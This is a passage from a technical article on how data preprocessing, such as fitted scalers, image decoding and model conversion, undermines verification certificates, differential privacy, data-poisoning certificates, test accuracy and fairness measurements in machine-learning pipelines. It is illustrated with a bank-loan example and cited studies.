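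The preprocessing can weaken it too. Murray's search of test images covered only pixel intensities between 0 and 1, and folding a scaler can unintentionally produce large rounding errors. At 1/128 of a pascal above the mean, the pressure chamber's folded scaler returns 0.125 instead of 0.15625. Suppose the model raises an alarm if the standardised pressure is above 0.14. The next float32 reading up has an exact standardised value of 0.3125, so both readings should raise the alarm. A certificate around the higher reading with a radius of 0.16 standard deviations covers the lower one and is correct in real arithmetic. But it is false for the folded float32 program, where only the higher reading raises the alarm. The unfolded program doesn't have this problem. The false certificate's radius is about 80,000 times the largest that Murray found in his unaltered float32 networks.

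## What if the preprocessing in use is not the one that was verified?

A wrong scaling constant can move a model input by a tenth or more, whereas rounding usually moves it by less than a millionth. In terms of the transfer rule, the proof on T still holds, but the deployed preprocessing maps some members of S outside T.

Suppose the bank wants to approve every applicant aged 45 to 75 with an income of at least $32,000. With the original constants, these applicants have a standardised age between 0.5 and 3.5 and a standardised income of at least −0.9. Their lowest score is 2 × 0.5 − 0.9 = 0.1, so the verifier proves that the model approves them all. A scheduled job then refits the scaler on newer applications, in which ages vary more, and the standard deviation of age rises from 10 to 12.5. Nobody retrains the model. A 45-year-old now has a standardised age of 5/12.5 = 0.4, and with an income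 of $32,000 gets a score of 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1, so the bank refuses the loan. The certificate is still correct for standardised ages from 0.5 to 3.5, but 0.5 now corresponds to an age of 46.25 instead of 45.

### Faults that leave the model untouched

Engineers call this kind of mismatch training–serving skew. *Feature Freshness Budgets for Real-Time ML Inference Under Stream Lag* (2026) defines it as a discrepancy between a model's feature values in training and in production. The table shows how several such faults would affect the 45-year-old who earns $32,000.

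| Preprocessing in use | Model input (income, age) | Score | Effect on applicants in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| As verified | −0.9, 0.5 | 0.1 | None |
| No scaling | 32,000, 45 | 32,090 | The bank approves everyone |
| Scaling applied twice | −2.5, −3.95 | −10.4 | The bank refuses everyone |
| Income in thousands of dollars | −2.5, 0.5 | −1.5 | Income hardly matters, and approval starts at about 52½ |
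| Scaled columns in the wrong order | 0.5, −0.9 | −1.3 | Income gets twice the weight of age instead of half |
| Standard deviation of age from another training run | −0.9, 0.4 | −0.1 | A year of age adds 0.16 to the score instead of 0.2 |

If a fault made the bank approve or refuse every applicant, somebody would soon notice. The last three faults are harder to spot because the bank still approves some applicants and refuses others.

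A programmer can also accidentally refit the scaler in service by calling fit_transform instead of applying the stored constants. If applications arrive in pairs, the older applicant's age always becomes 1 and the younger one's −1. Income also becomes 1 or −1, or 0 if both earn the same, so it can never outweigh age. The bank therefore approves the older applicant and refuses the younger, whatever they earn.

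### What the faults cost in practice

Most measurements of such faults come from image classifiers and date from 2019 to 2023, so those bugs may have since been fixed. A photograph usually arrives as a JPEG file, which a library must decode into pixels and resize. Libraries take different shortcuts in both steps.

*SysNoise* (2023) benchmarks more than 20 models, each trained with one fixed set-up and tested with parts of that set-up replaced. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, classified 76.39% of the test images correctly with its original preprocessing. Changing the decoder lowered accuracy by about 1 percentage point, and changing the resizing method lowered it by 0.75 points on average and 1.69 at worst. Switching from float32 to float16 made no measurable difference. All the changes combined, including one inside the network, lowered accuracy by 3.95 points. A tiny network designed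 for microcontrollers lost up to 9.31 points from a change of resizing method alone.

Matching the resizing method by name isn't enough, because methods with the same name can give different results in different libraries. In a separate experiment, a ResNet-50 trained on images resized with Pillow's "bilinear" method scored 76.57%. With OpenCV's "bilinear" method it scored 75.35%, and with the worst of the six methods tested it scored 72.09%. When the training used a random mixture of methods, the lowest score rose to 75.79%. Such training makes the classifier less sensitive to the resizing method, but a proof still has to cover the method that the deployed program uses.

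Outright mistakes reduce accuracy more. In *ML-EXray*, Qiu, Vavelidou and colleagues (2021) introduced one mistake at a time into image classifiers on Android phones. Accuracy fell by 1 to 3 points with the wrong resizing method, 7 to 19 with the red and blue channels swapped, up to 20 with pixels scaled to between 0 and 1 instead of −1 and 1, and 21 to 39 with the picture rotated 90 degrees. None of these mistakes causes an error message. With the wrong scale, for example, a black pixel becomes 0, which is mid-grey on the scale the network was trained with, so the picture only looks washed out.

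Converting the model can also change it. Qiu and colleagues found that conversion to a phone format lowered accuracy by 1 to 2 points even when the weights stayed in 32-bit floating point. With 8-bit integers, faulty operations in TensorFlow Lite, Google's software for running models on phones, reduced some versions of the MobileNet network to 0% accuracy. *An Empirical Study towards Characterizing Deep Learning Development and Deployment* (2019) reports an image that a TensorFlow network assigned to class 0 and its counterpart in another framework, CNTK, assigned to class 8. In 2025, Cordeiro and colleagues still described conversion to ONNX as largely manual and unverified.

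It is harder to say how often these faults occur. *An Empirical Study on Deployment Faults of Deep Learning Based Mobile Applications* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2021) classified 304 faults that developers had reported on Stack Overflow and GitHub. Of these, 48.4% arose during model conversion, but most of those produced an error message. In about 39 cases the app ran normally but gave unexpected results. Fixing the preprocessing or the output conversion resolved 48.7% of those cases, or about 6% of all the faults. The sample contains only faults that a developer noticed and asked about, so it probably underrepresents silent ones.

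*Privacy-Preserving Model and Preprocessing Verification for Machine Learning* (Li, Halimi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an outside verifier can detect preprocessing mistakes without the original data or code. The verifier receives a copy of the training data with random noise added to protect privacy, then trains one model with the correct preprocessing and others with steps missing, such as scaling or the removal of duplicates. The verifier then applies a classifier, trained on these models' predictions and explanations, to the model under examination. With little or no noise, the classifier's accuracy at detecting whether any step was missing was usually above 80%. Its accuracy at identifying which of 15 combinations of steps had been applied was at most about 60%. With heavy noise, detecting a missing step was sometimes little better than guessing.

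This method examines the preprocessing used in training, so it would not detect a scaler refitted later. The experiment may contain a similar fault. Li and colleagues scaled their test data separately from their training data to avoid leaking information between them. If they fitted a second scaler to do this, they scaled the test inputs with different constants from the training inputs, although with hundreds of test records the difference was probably small.

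### Which checks catch which faults

A program can check at run time that every model input lies in the verified range. The bank's form accepts ages from 18 to 75, so a standardised age must lie between −2.2 and 3.5. This check catches missing scaling, which gives 45 for our applicant, and double scaling, which gives −3.95. It misses the last three faults in the table, because all their values are in range. Even the income of −2.5 passes, since it could belong to someone who earns almost nothing.

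The average over a day's applications would reveal that income was in thousands, because the mean standardised income would be about −2.5 instead of roughly zero. It can't reveal a scaler that refits on every batch, because refitting gives each batch a mean of exactly zero and a standard deviation of exactly one. The faulty data would then match the expected statistics better than correct data would.

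Comparing the verified and deployed preprocessing on the same raw records is more reliable if the records are well chosen. The applicant aged 40 who earns $58,000 can't reveal the changed standard deviation, because 40 is the mean age and becomes zero whatever the standard deviation is. If both versions are linear, the same few records that check a folded layer will detect any difference larger than rounding. Clipping or binning requires extra records for each piece.

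Qiu and colleagues built a tool for such comparisons. It records the intermediate results on the phone, runs the same data through a reference pipeline and compares the results layer by layer. If the results already differ at the model input, the fault is in the preprocessing. The check takes fewer than 15 lines of code and adds at most 3 milliseconds per image while the app runs, although recording every layer takes much longer. The reference pipeline must be correct, but app developers often have to write their own without knowing how the training data were prepared, and may make the same mistake in both pipelines.

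For images, it helps to store the decoded pixels along with the original files. *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (2021) describes a benchmark that distributes its images as arrays, already decoded and resized, so that all users start from identical values. A deployment test could compare the phone's decoding of the JPEG files with such arrays.

### Shipping the preprocessing with the model

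Many companies try to prevent skew by using the same preprocessing code in training and in service, often with a feature store, a database that supplies computed features to both. The transformations can still differ if the constants are stored separately. The bank's refitted scaler, for example, runs the same code as before, but with 12.5 in place of 10. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) therefore goes too far in claiming that this approach guarantees exactly the same transformations.

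A feature store can also supply outdated values. *Feature Freshness Budgets for Real-Time ML Inference Under Stream Lag* points out that shared code doesn't address the delay between an event and the update of the stored feature. If an applicant's income has just fallen, the bank's proof applies to the old income until the store is updated.

Exporting the preprocessing and the model as one file keeps the constants and the weights together, so the bank can verify that file and deploy it unchanged. Refitting the scaler produces a new file, which somebody has to approve.

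But deployment can separate the preprocessing from the model again. Chen and colleagues describe a developer whose model failed to run on a phone's graphics processor because the processor didn't support some of the preprocessing and output operations. The solution was to convert only the part of the model between those operations. The app then has to carry out the missing steps in its own code, which the proof about the original file doesn't cover.

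A single file also doesn't completely define the computation. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, the ONNX documentation describes the convolution operator in one sentence, without a mathematical definition, and refers to other libraries for details of several other operators. Two programs can therefore run the same file and produce different outputs, so the comparison on shared inputs has to be done on the device that will be used. A working group in the ONNX community is preparing a version of the standard for safety-related systems (the safety-related profile), which might solve some of these problems, but Cordeiro and colleagues called the effort "still embryonic" in 2025.

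### Binding a certificate to the files it describes

Vehicle hashes only the network and dataset files, but a certificate can list the hashes of everything it depends on, including the scaling constants. *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (Mukhopadhyay and Nalla, 2026) sets out general conditions for reusing the result of an earlier check. An authorised person or program must have signed the record, and the check must have passed recently enough. The rules for the check and the intended use of the system must be unchanged. The hash of every declared dependency must match that of the version about to be released.

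For the bank, the dependencies would be the model, the scaling constants, the order of the features, the preprocessing code and its library versions. Refitting the scaler would change the digest of the constants and block the release until someone dealt with the change.

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla built a release gate that enforces these conditions and tested it on nine faulty releases. For example, one presented a result edited after signing, and another reused a certificate from a different deployment. The gate blocked eight, while a simpler gate that mainly verified signatures blocked three. The release that got through had left the definition of the groups in a fairness test off its list of dependencies. That definition had changed, but all the listed digests still matched, and no gate of this kind can detect such an omission.

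To find out how common these omissions are, Mukhopadhyay and Nalla replayed the histories of 714 public projects that use Data Version Control (DVC). This tool divides a pipeline into stages and reruns a stage only when one of its declared inputs changes. For each of the 38,083 commits (saved sets of changes) in these histories, they compared the stages that DVC would rerun with those whose code or configuration had changed.

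Reusing earlier results avoided 83.4% of the stage runs. But in 3.3% of commits, DVC would have reused a result even though code or configuration behind it had changed, and this happened at least once in 31% of the projects. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla examined 40 of these cases by hand and confirmed a missing dependency in 36. In 14 of the 40, the change had plausibly altered the result, which suggests that about 1.2% of all commits had a materially outdated result.

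One of the affected projects predicts which customers will leave a company. A commit added 13 features to a list in a configuration file. The data-loading stage used this list but didn't declare it as a dependency, so DVC would have kept the old training table, without the new features. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla ran the stage before and after the commit and confirmed that its output changed.

Another case comes from the office that values homes for property tax in Cook County, Illinois. The office's code was meant to raise any estimate below 1 to 1 before calculating how uniform the valuations were. Instead, it lowered every estimate above 1 to 1, so a $250,000 valuation would have entered the calculation as 1. A commit in January 2024 corrected the mistake by changing one function name, but the evaluation stage didn't declare its own script as a dependency, so DVC would have kept the old statistics.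 The replay found outdated results in 83 of the 264 commits before the office declared its scripts, and in none of the 141 commits afterwards.

Declaring every file that a stage's code imports can be automated. In the replay, this reduced the share of commits with outdated results from 3.3% to 0.4% and still avoided 81.6% of the stage runs. Library versions are a larger gap. If any change to the files that list them might make results outdated, the original share rises from 3.3% to 13.2%. Also rerunning the Python stages after such changes lowers it to 0.4%, but requires running 26.2% of stages, compared with 16.6% under DVC's own rule.

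These rates may not apply to companies, because many public projects are coursework or hobbies and most commits are never released. Rerunning affected stages also produced little evidence, since only three of 40 sampled cases gave a usable comparison. The output had changed in one of those. The stages in the replay prepare data, train models and measure accuracy rather than prove properties, but a formal certificate depends on the same kind of list.

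The verifier doesn't always have to run again when the digest changes. If only the scaler has changed, the bank can check whether the new constants still map the required applicants into the verified set. It can also leave room for future refits by verifying a wider range, such as standardised ages from 0.46 to 4.5 instead of 0.5 to 3.5. The lowest score is then 0.92 − 0.9 = 0.02, so the proof still succeeds. If the mean age and the constants for income stay the same, this proof covers applicants aged 45 to 75 for any standard deviation of age from 7.8 to 10.8 years. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla's conditions allow a comparison like this in place of identical digests, provided the policy states it explicitly.

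### Cryptographic evidence across the pipeline

Digests identify the files presented for release, but a customer can't see which files the bank's server uses. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) proposes a way to provide evidence of this. At each step, the company publishes a commitment, which fixes a dataset or a set of weights without revealing it. It then supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that it ran a computation correctly on the committed data without revealing that data. Each step starts from the commitments of the previous one, so the chain could run from the raw data through training to an individual prediction.

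When Balan and colleagues wrote, no complete chain of proofs existed, and preprocessing was one of the gaps. Proofs of training and prediction usually start from data already normalised and converted to the model's format. Balan and colleagues suggest starting from the raw data and including the conversion in the proof. They knew of only one scheme for proving principal component analysis in a machine-learning setting. Proofs of image edits are more advanced. An early system took about five minutes to prove an edit to a 128 × 128 pixel image, and a later one was about 100 times faster.

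Verification must also link training to prediction. A proof of training shows that the company trained some model correctly, and a proof of prediction shows that some model produced the answer. Neither shows that the two models are the same, and the proofs often round the weights differently, which makes them hard to connect. ZKAudit connects them, and an audit with it costs from $108 to $8,456, depending on the question.

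Such a proof shows only that the company ran the computation it committed to. If the bank commits to a scaler with a standard deviation of 12.5, it can prove that it processed the 45-year-old's application as committed and still refuse the loan. To show that the formal certificate covers this decision, the bank would also have to prove that the committed scaler and model are the ones named in the certificate.

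## Do guarantees about training survive preprocessing that is fitted to the data?

The certificates in the previous sections cover one fitted pipeline. Other guarantees cover the learning algorithm, comparing the models it would produce from different training sets. A privacy guarantee, for example, limits how much the model can reveal about any one person's record. A guarantee against corrupted data limits how much an attacker can achieve by tampering with a few records.

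Guarantees about training usually assume that changing one record changes one row of the learner's input. A fitted scaler breaks this assumption because its constants depend on every record, so changing one record can change every row. The guarantee then has to cover the scaler and the learner together, unless the constants come from somewhere other than the training data.

Suppose the bank trains on 1,000 applicants with a mean income of $50,000 and a standard deviation of $20,000. Someone then adds a record with an income of $1 billion.

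| | Without the new record | With the new record |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | $50,000 | $1,048,951 |
| Standard deviation | $20,000 | about $31.6 million |
| Standardised value of $58,000 | 0.4 | −0.0314 |
| Standardised value of $22,000 | −1.4 | −0.0325 |

The mean rises by about a million dollars. The two applicants in the table used to differ by 1.8 standard deviations and now differ by about 0.001, so income barely distinguishes any applicant except the newcomer.

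### Privacy behind a fitted scaler

Differential privacy is the standard formal definition of privacy for algorithms that learn from personal data. A randomised algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all datasets S and S′ that differ in one record and every set O of possible outputs,

P(A(S) ∈ O) ≤ e^ε × P(A(S′) ∈ O) + δ

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, one person's record can make any outcome at most about 10.5% more likely. Algorithms achieve this by adding random noise in proportion to their sensitivity, which is the most that one record can change the result before noise is added. The Laplace mechanism, for example, adds noise with a typical size of sensitivity/ε.

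Anything computed from a private output is also private, provided the computation doesn't use the data again. No such rule applies to steps before the private algorithm. Suppose the bank publishes the number of applicants whose standardised income is above zero, plus Laplace noise. If the standardised table were fixed, adding a row would change the count by at most 1, so noise of size 10 would give ε = 0.1. But adding the billionaire also raises the mean above everyone else's income. If 500 of the original applicants earned more than average, the count falls from 500 to 1, and the noise can't hide the difference. The true ε is 499 × 0.1, or about 50.

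Ganev, Annamalai and colleagues (2025), in *The Importance of Being Discrete*, showed a similar leak in programs that generate artificial records from private ones. These programs first sort the values in each numerical column into bins between the column's minimum and maximum, the same two constants that min-max scaling uses. Many implementations read the minimum and maximum directly from the private data. Ganev and colleagues chose a wine record whose values in two columns, 289 and 440, were well above the largest in the other records, 146.5 and 366.5 respectively. They ran an attack that tries to determine from the artificial data whether this record was in the original data.

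The attack succeeded almost every time when the program read the limits from the data, even though the generator itself was private with ε = 1. When the limits were supplied from outside or estimated privately, its success fell to about the level of guessing in all but one case. Estimating the limits privately made the artificial data 2.5% to 8% less useful on average, depending on the binning method. The attack also did little better than guessing against a record within the range of the others, so most of the leak probably came from the limits, though other attacks might reveal other leaks.

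### What non-private scaling costs

Even if one person can change all n rows, some protection remains, because the privacy parameter is at most n times as large. *Provable Privacy with Non-Private Pre-Processing* (Hu, Sanyal and Schölkopf, 2024) improves on this crude bound by using the fact that most rows change only slightly.

Hu and colleagues' proof compares two datasets that share all but one record. Each dataset has its own scaling constants, so the two scaled tables differ in every row. The proof uses a third table, which takes the shared records as scaled in the second dataset and the remaining record as scaled in the first. This table differs from the second in only one row, so the learner's ordinary privacy guarantee covers that difference. It differs slightly from the first in all the shared rows. A stronger guarantee, which they call smooth, covers this difference by limiting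 how much the learner's output can change when the rows move by a given total distance.

For standardisation, they show that a row moves by at most

2/(nσ³) + 2/(nσ)

where σ is the smallest standard deviation that any feature has in any dataset the guarantee covers. Over n rows, the total is at most 2/σ³ + 2/σ, which doesn't depend on n. The result requires every raw record to have a Euclidean length of at most 1, so the bank would first have to clip and rescale its incomes using publicly known limits.

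The table applies their formulas for the Laplace mechanism to a dataset of 1,000 records. The formulas use a variant called Rényi differential privacy, which limits a kind of average of the probability ratios rather than each ratio individually.

| Preprocessing | Factor by which the privacy parameter grows | Example | Factor in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling blanks with the mean | 1 + 2p/(n − p), for p missing values | 50 missing values | 1.1 |
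| Principal components | 1 + 12.2/g, where g is the smallest gap between the last eigenvalue kept and the first one dropped | g = 0.1 | 123 |
| Standardisation | 1 + 4/σ³ | σ = 0.1 | 4,001 |

Hu and colleagues describe the extra weakening of the guarantee as typically minimal and constant. It doesn't grow with the number of records, but for standardisation it can be very large. If the bank clips incomes at $200,000 and divides by that limit, the standard deviation of $20,000 becomes 0.1 and the factor is 4,001. The crude argument gives a factor equal to the number of records, so in this example the new bound is better only for datasets of more than 4,001 records. The new bound also gets worse with more features. Records have a length of at most 1, so the smallest of d standard deviations can't exceed 1/√d, and with 28 features the factor is at least 594.

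Two of their published formulas for standardisation appear to give values that are too small. For the Gaussian mechanism and for noisy gradient descent, the extra term should depend on the square of the total distance, and therefore on 1/σ⁶. The entries for the other preprocessing steps do use the square, but those for standardisation contain 1/σ³. With σ = 0.5, this understates the extra term by a factor of 32.

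The guarantee also covers only datasets whose standard deviations are at least σ. The bank can't check this and proceed if the data pass, because the result depends on private records. Hu and colleagues solve the same problem for principal components with a method called propose-test-release. The program calculates how many records would have to change before the data broke the condition, adds noise to that number, and returns nothing unless the noisy number is large enough. They suggest the method would work for other steps too, but give the details only for principal components followed by noisy gradient descent.

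### Public or private constants

The simplest remedy is to take the constants from public data. If the bank standardises incomes with a mean and standard deviation from published national statistics, each applicant again affects only one row, and the learner's guarantee applies unchanged. The standardised incomes won't have a mean of exactly zero, but most learners don't need that.

The other option is to compute the constants privately. With incomes clipped to between $0 and $200,000, replacing one of 1,000 records moves the mean by at most $200. For ε = 0.1, the Laplace mechanism adds noise of about $2,000, or a tenth of a standard deviation. With 100,000 records, the noise would be about $20. The standard deviation must also be computed privately, and the values of ε add up. If the bank uses 0.1 for each constant and 0.8 for training, the total is ε = 1.

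In *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model*, Alrawajfeh, Diaconu and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on five datasets with PrivTab, a pretrained classifier that condenses a private table into a noisy summary. They divided a fixed privacy budget between the scaling constants and the classifier, and had a language model choose the clipping limits from public descriptions of the columns rather than from the data. On four of the five datasets, the classifier did about as well with these limits as with the true minima and maxima, which would have leaked information. Their main comparison, on 33 datasets, uses idealised preprocessing for every method, so it leaves out the effect of private preprocessing. They also proved the main privacy bounds in the proof checker Lean, but note that the proofs don't verify the exact software that runs.

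Ranks avoid the problem of extreme values because adding a record moves every other record's rank by at most one place, whether the new income is $1 million or $1 billion. *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Differentially Private PCA* (2025) uses a rank-based normalisation and calculates the privacy loss of the normalisation and the principal components together.

Private preprocessing can still contain bugs. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) audited 12 open-source privacy libraries and found 13 violations. The audit tool runs a program on a dataset and records the output of each noisy step, then reruns the program on a neighbouring dataset, substituting the recorded outputs. Any other value meant to be independent of the data should then be the same in both runs, and the input to each noisy step should differ by no more than its declared sensitivity.

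Several of the bugs were in preprocessing. One library took the range of each column from the private data. Another clipped the data, then computed its result from the unclipped version. Many libraries mishandled missing values coded as NaN, which can pass through clipping because comparisons with NaN return false. The audit found no fault in Diffprivlib's standard scaler, but the tool tests particular pairs of datasets and can't prove that a library is private.

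### Corrupted training data

In a poisoning attack, someone inserts or alters training records to change what the model learns. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) treats poisoning and privacy in one framework, because both depend on how much the model can change when the training data change. A certificate against poisoning guarantees that a prediction stays the same for every training set within a given number of changes of the original.

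*Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020) presents a defence with a short proof. A fixed rule assigns each training record to one of k groups using only that record. Each classifier trains on one group, and the classifiers vote. Adding or removing a record affects one group and so changes at most one vote. Each changed vote narrows the winner's lead by at most 2, so if 701 of 1,200 classifiers vote for the winning class and 300 for the runner-up, the winner survives any 200 insertions or deletions. On handwritten digits, the method was 95.85% accurate with 1,200 groups, and its predictions for half of the test images were correct and certified to withstand 448 insertions or deletions.

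The proof fails if all the groups share a scaler fitted to the whole training set, because one inserted record then changes the input of all 1,200 classifiers. The existing code that the experiments built on had this fault. *Deep Partition Aggregation* calls it a minor error and corrects it by computing the scaling constants separately for each group. The practical effect was probably tiny, since one image barely changes the average brightness of 60,000, but the theorem would no longer apply because even a tiny shift could change several votes.

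A shared scaler is safe if the attacker can change only the labels, because the scaler doesn't use them. For this kind of attack, the same work has a second method that lets every classifier learn from all the images without their labels. On small colour photographs, this method certified half of the test images against 392 changed labels, while the general method certified half of them against 9 insertions or deletions.

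Other methods follow the training process. *Abstract Gradient Training* bounds the model's weights after each update, which is sound but can be too conservative. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) introduces the first method both sound and complete. It encodes the entire training run as one optimisation problem, with the starting weights and the order of the data fixed.

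To cover attacks on raw data, such a calculation has to let the scaling constants vary too. Suppose an attacker replaces 10 typical records of the bank's 1,000 with incomes of $200,000. The mean rises to $51,500 and the standard deviation to about $24,900, so the standardised value of a $58,000 income falls from 0.4 to 0.26. A calculation that starts from the standardised table and alters 10 rows leaves out this shift in the other 990 rows and in every later applicant's model input. Its certificate therefore covers only tampering that happens after scaling.

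This matters for any method whose experiments normalise the data first. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025), for example, centres its data and rescales every record to a length of at most 1. If the normalisation constants come from trusted data, the problem disappears, because each raw record again determines just one scaled record.

In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) measured how much an attacker can gain by influencing a fitted step that removes outliers, meaning records too far from the average of their class. When the defender knew the true averages, the classifier of handwritten 1s and 7s had a certified error of at most 7%, even with 30% poisoned data added. When the defender computed the averages from the poisoned data, an attack raised the error to 40%. They could still certify this defence with 5% or less poisoned data. The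 certificates are approximate because they rely on the assumptions that training error is close to test error and that removing outliers hardly affects the clean data.

### Test data in the fitting step

Accuracy on test data is an unbiased estimate only if nothing in the pipeline depends on the test records. A common mistake is to fit the scaler to the whole table before splitting the data into training and test sets.

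With ordinary data, this usually has little effect. If the bank fits the scaler to all 1,000 records instead of the 800 training records, the mean typically moves by about 0.016 standard deviations, or about $320. Training an unregularised linear model adjusts its weights to compensate, so its predictions don't change. The effect can be large if the test set contains an extreme value such as the billion-dollar income, but it may lower the measured accuracy instead of raising it.

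Selecting features by how well they predict the label is far more dangerous. Suppose coin tosses decide the labels of 100 applicants and all 10,000 yes-or-no features recorded for each applicant. No classifier can be more than 50% accurate on new applicants, but the best of the 10,000 features will typically match about 69 of the 100 labels by chance. If the bank picks that feature using all 100 records and then tests it on 20 of them, the measured accuracy will be about 69% on average. If it picks the feature using only the other 80 records, the measured accuracy will average 50%, which is correct. Fitting a scaler to all 100 records would also leave the expected accuracy at 50%, because the scaler never uses the labels.

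Static analysis, which examines code without running it, can detect such leaks. An analyser can trace which records may have influenced each variable and raise an alarm if a fitting step used the test records before the split. *Data Leakage in Notebooks* (2022) applies static analysis to notebooks, the documents in which data scientists mix code and results. It reports that leakage is common in public ones and often passes through several steps, which makes it hard to spot by eye. If the analyser is sound and raises no alarm, the code contains none of the leaks it looks for.

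### How single steps change fairness

A preprocessing step can also change which groups benefit from the trained model. Biswas and Rajan studied 69 steps in 37 pipelines that make predictions about credit, income, bank marketing, reoffending and survival on the Titanic. They removed one step at a time, retrained the classifier and compared its predictions with the original pipeline's for the same test records. They replaced encoders, which can't simply be removed, with one-hot encoding. They repeated each experiment ten times.

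One of their measures takes the number of people in each group whom the step moves to a favourable prediction, subtracts the number it moves to an unfavourable one, and divides the result by the size of the group. The difference between the groups' values is the step's effect on fairness. For feature selection in the credit pipeline described earlier, the values are −0.011 for women and −0.036 for men, so the effect is 0.025 in favour of women.

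Standardisation was fair in most pipelines, but not all. On the German credit data, it favoured one sex in a pipeline with a random forest and the other in a pipeline with a nearest-neighbour classifier. The nearest-neighbour result is unsurprising. Scaling alone barely affects a forest, but the forest's pipeline also computed principal components, which scaling can change. Random variation between training runs may also have contributed, because the dataset has only 1,000 records and the test set only 300.

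Other steps had clearer effects:

- Deleting records with missing values introduced bias, probably because such records are more common in some groups. On the Titanic data, 20.2% of the rows had a missing value. Filling the gaps with averages was fairer.
- Keeping only a fixed number of the most predictive features often increased bias. A gentler method, which drops only the features that fail a statistical test, had little or no effect.
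- Adding or removing records to balance the classes caused the most bias of all, although people often recommend it as a way to improve fairness.

Biswas and Rajan also tried to offset the bias from one preprocessing step with the bias from another. On the German credit data, removing records to balance the classes made a nearest-neighbour classifier favour men. Min-max scaling shifted its predictions towards women by 0.095 on the measure above. This was the largest such shift from any scaler they tried, and it reduced the overall bias the most.

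These results are measurements on samples. The proofs of fairness for decision trees described earlier have no sampling error, but each covers only one fitted tree. A developer who tries several scalers and keeps the one that looks fairest on the test records also creates a leak of the kind described above. The measured fairness of that scaler will tend to be too optimistic, and only new records can give an unbiased estimate.
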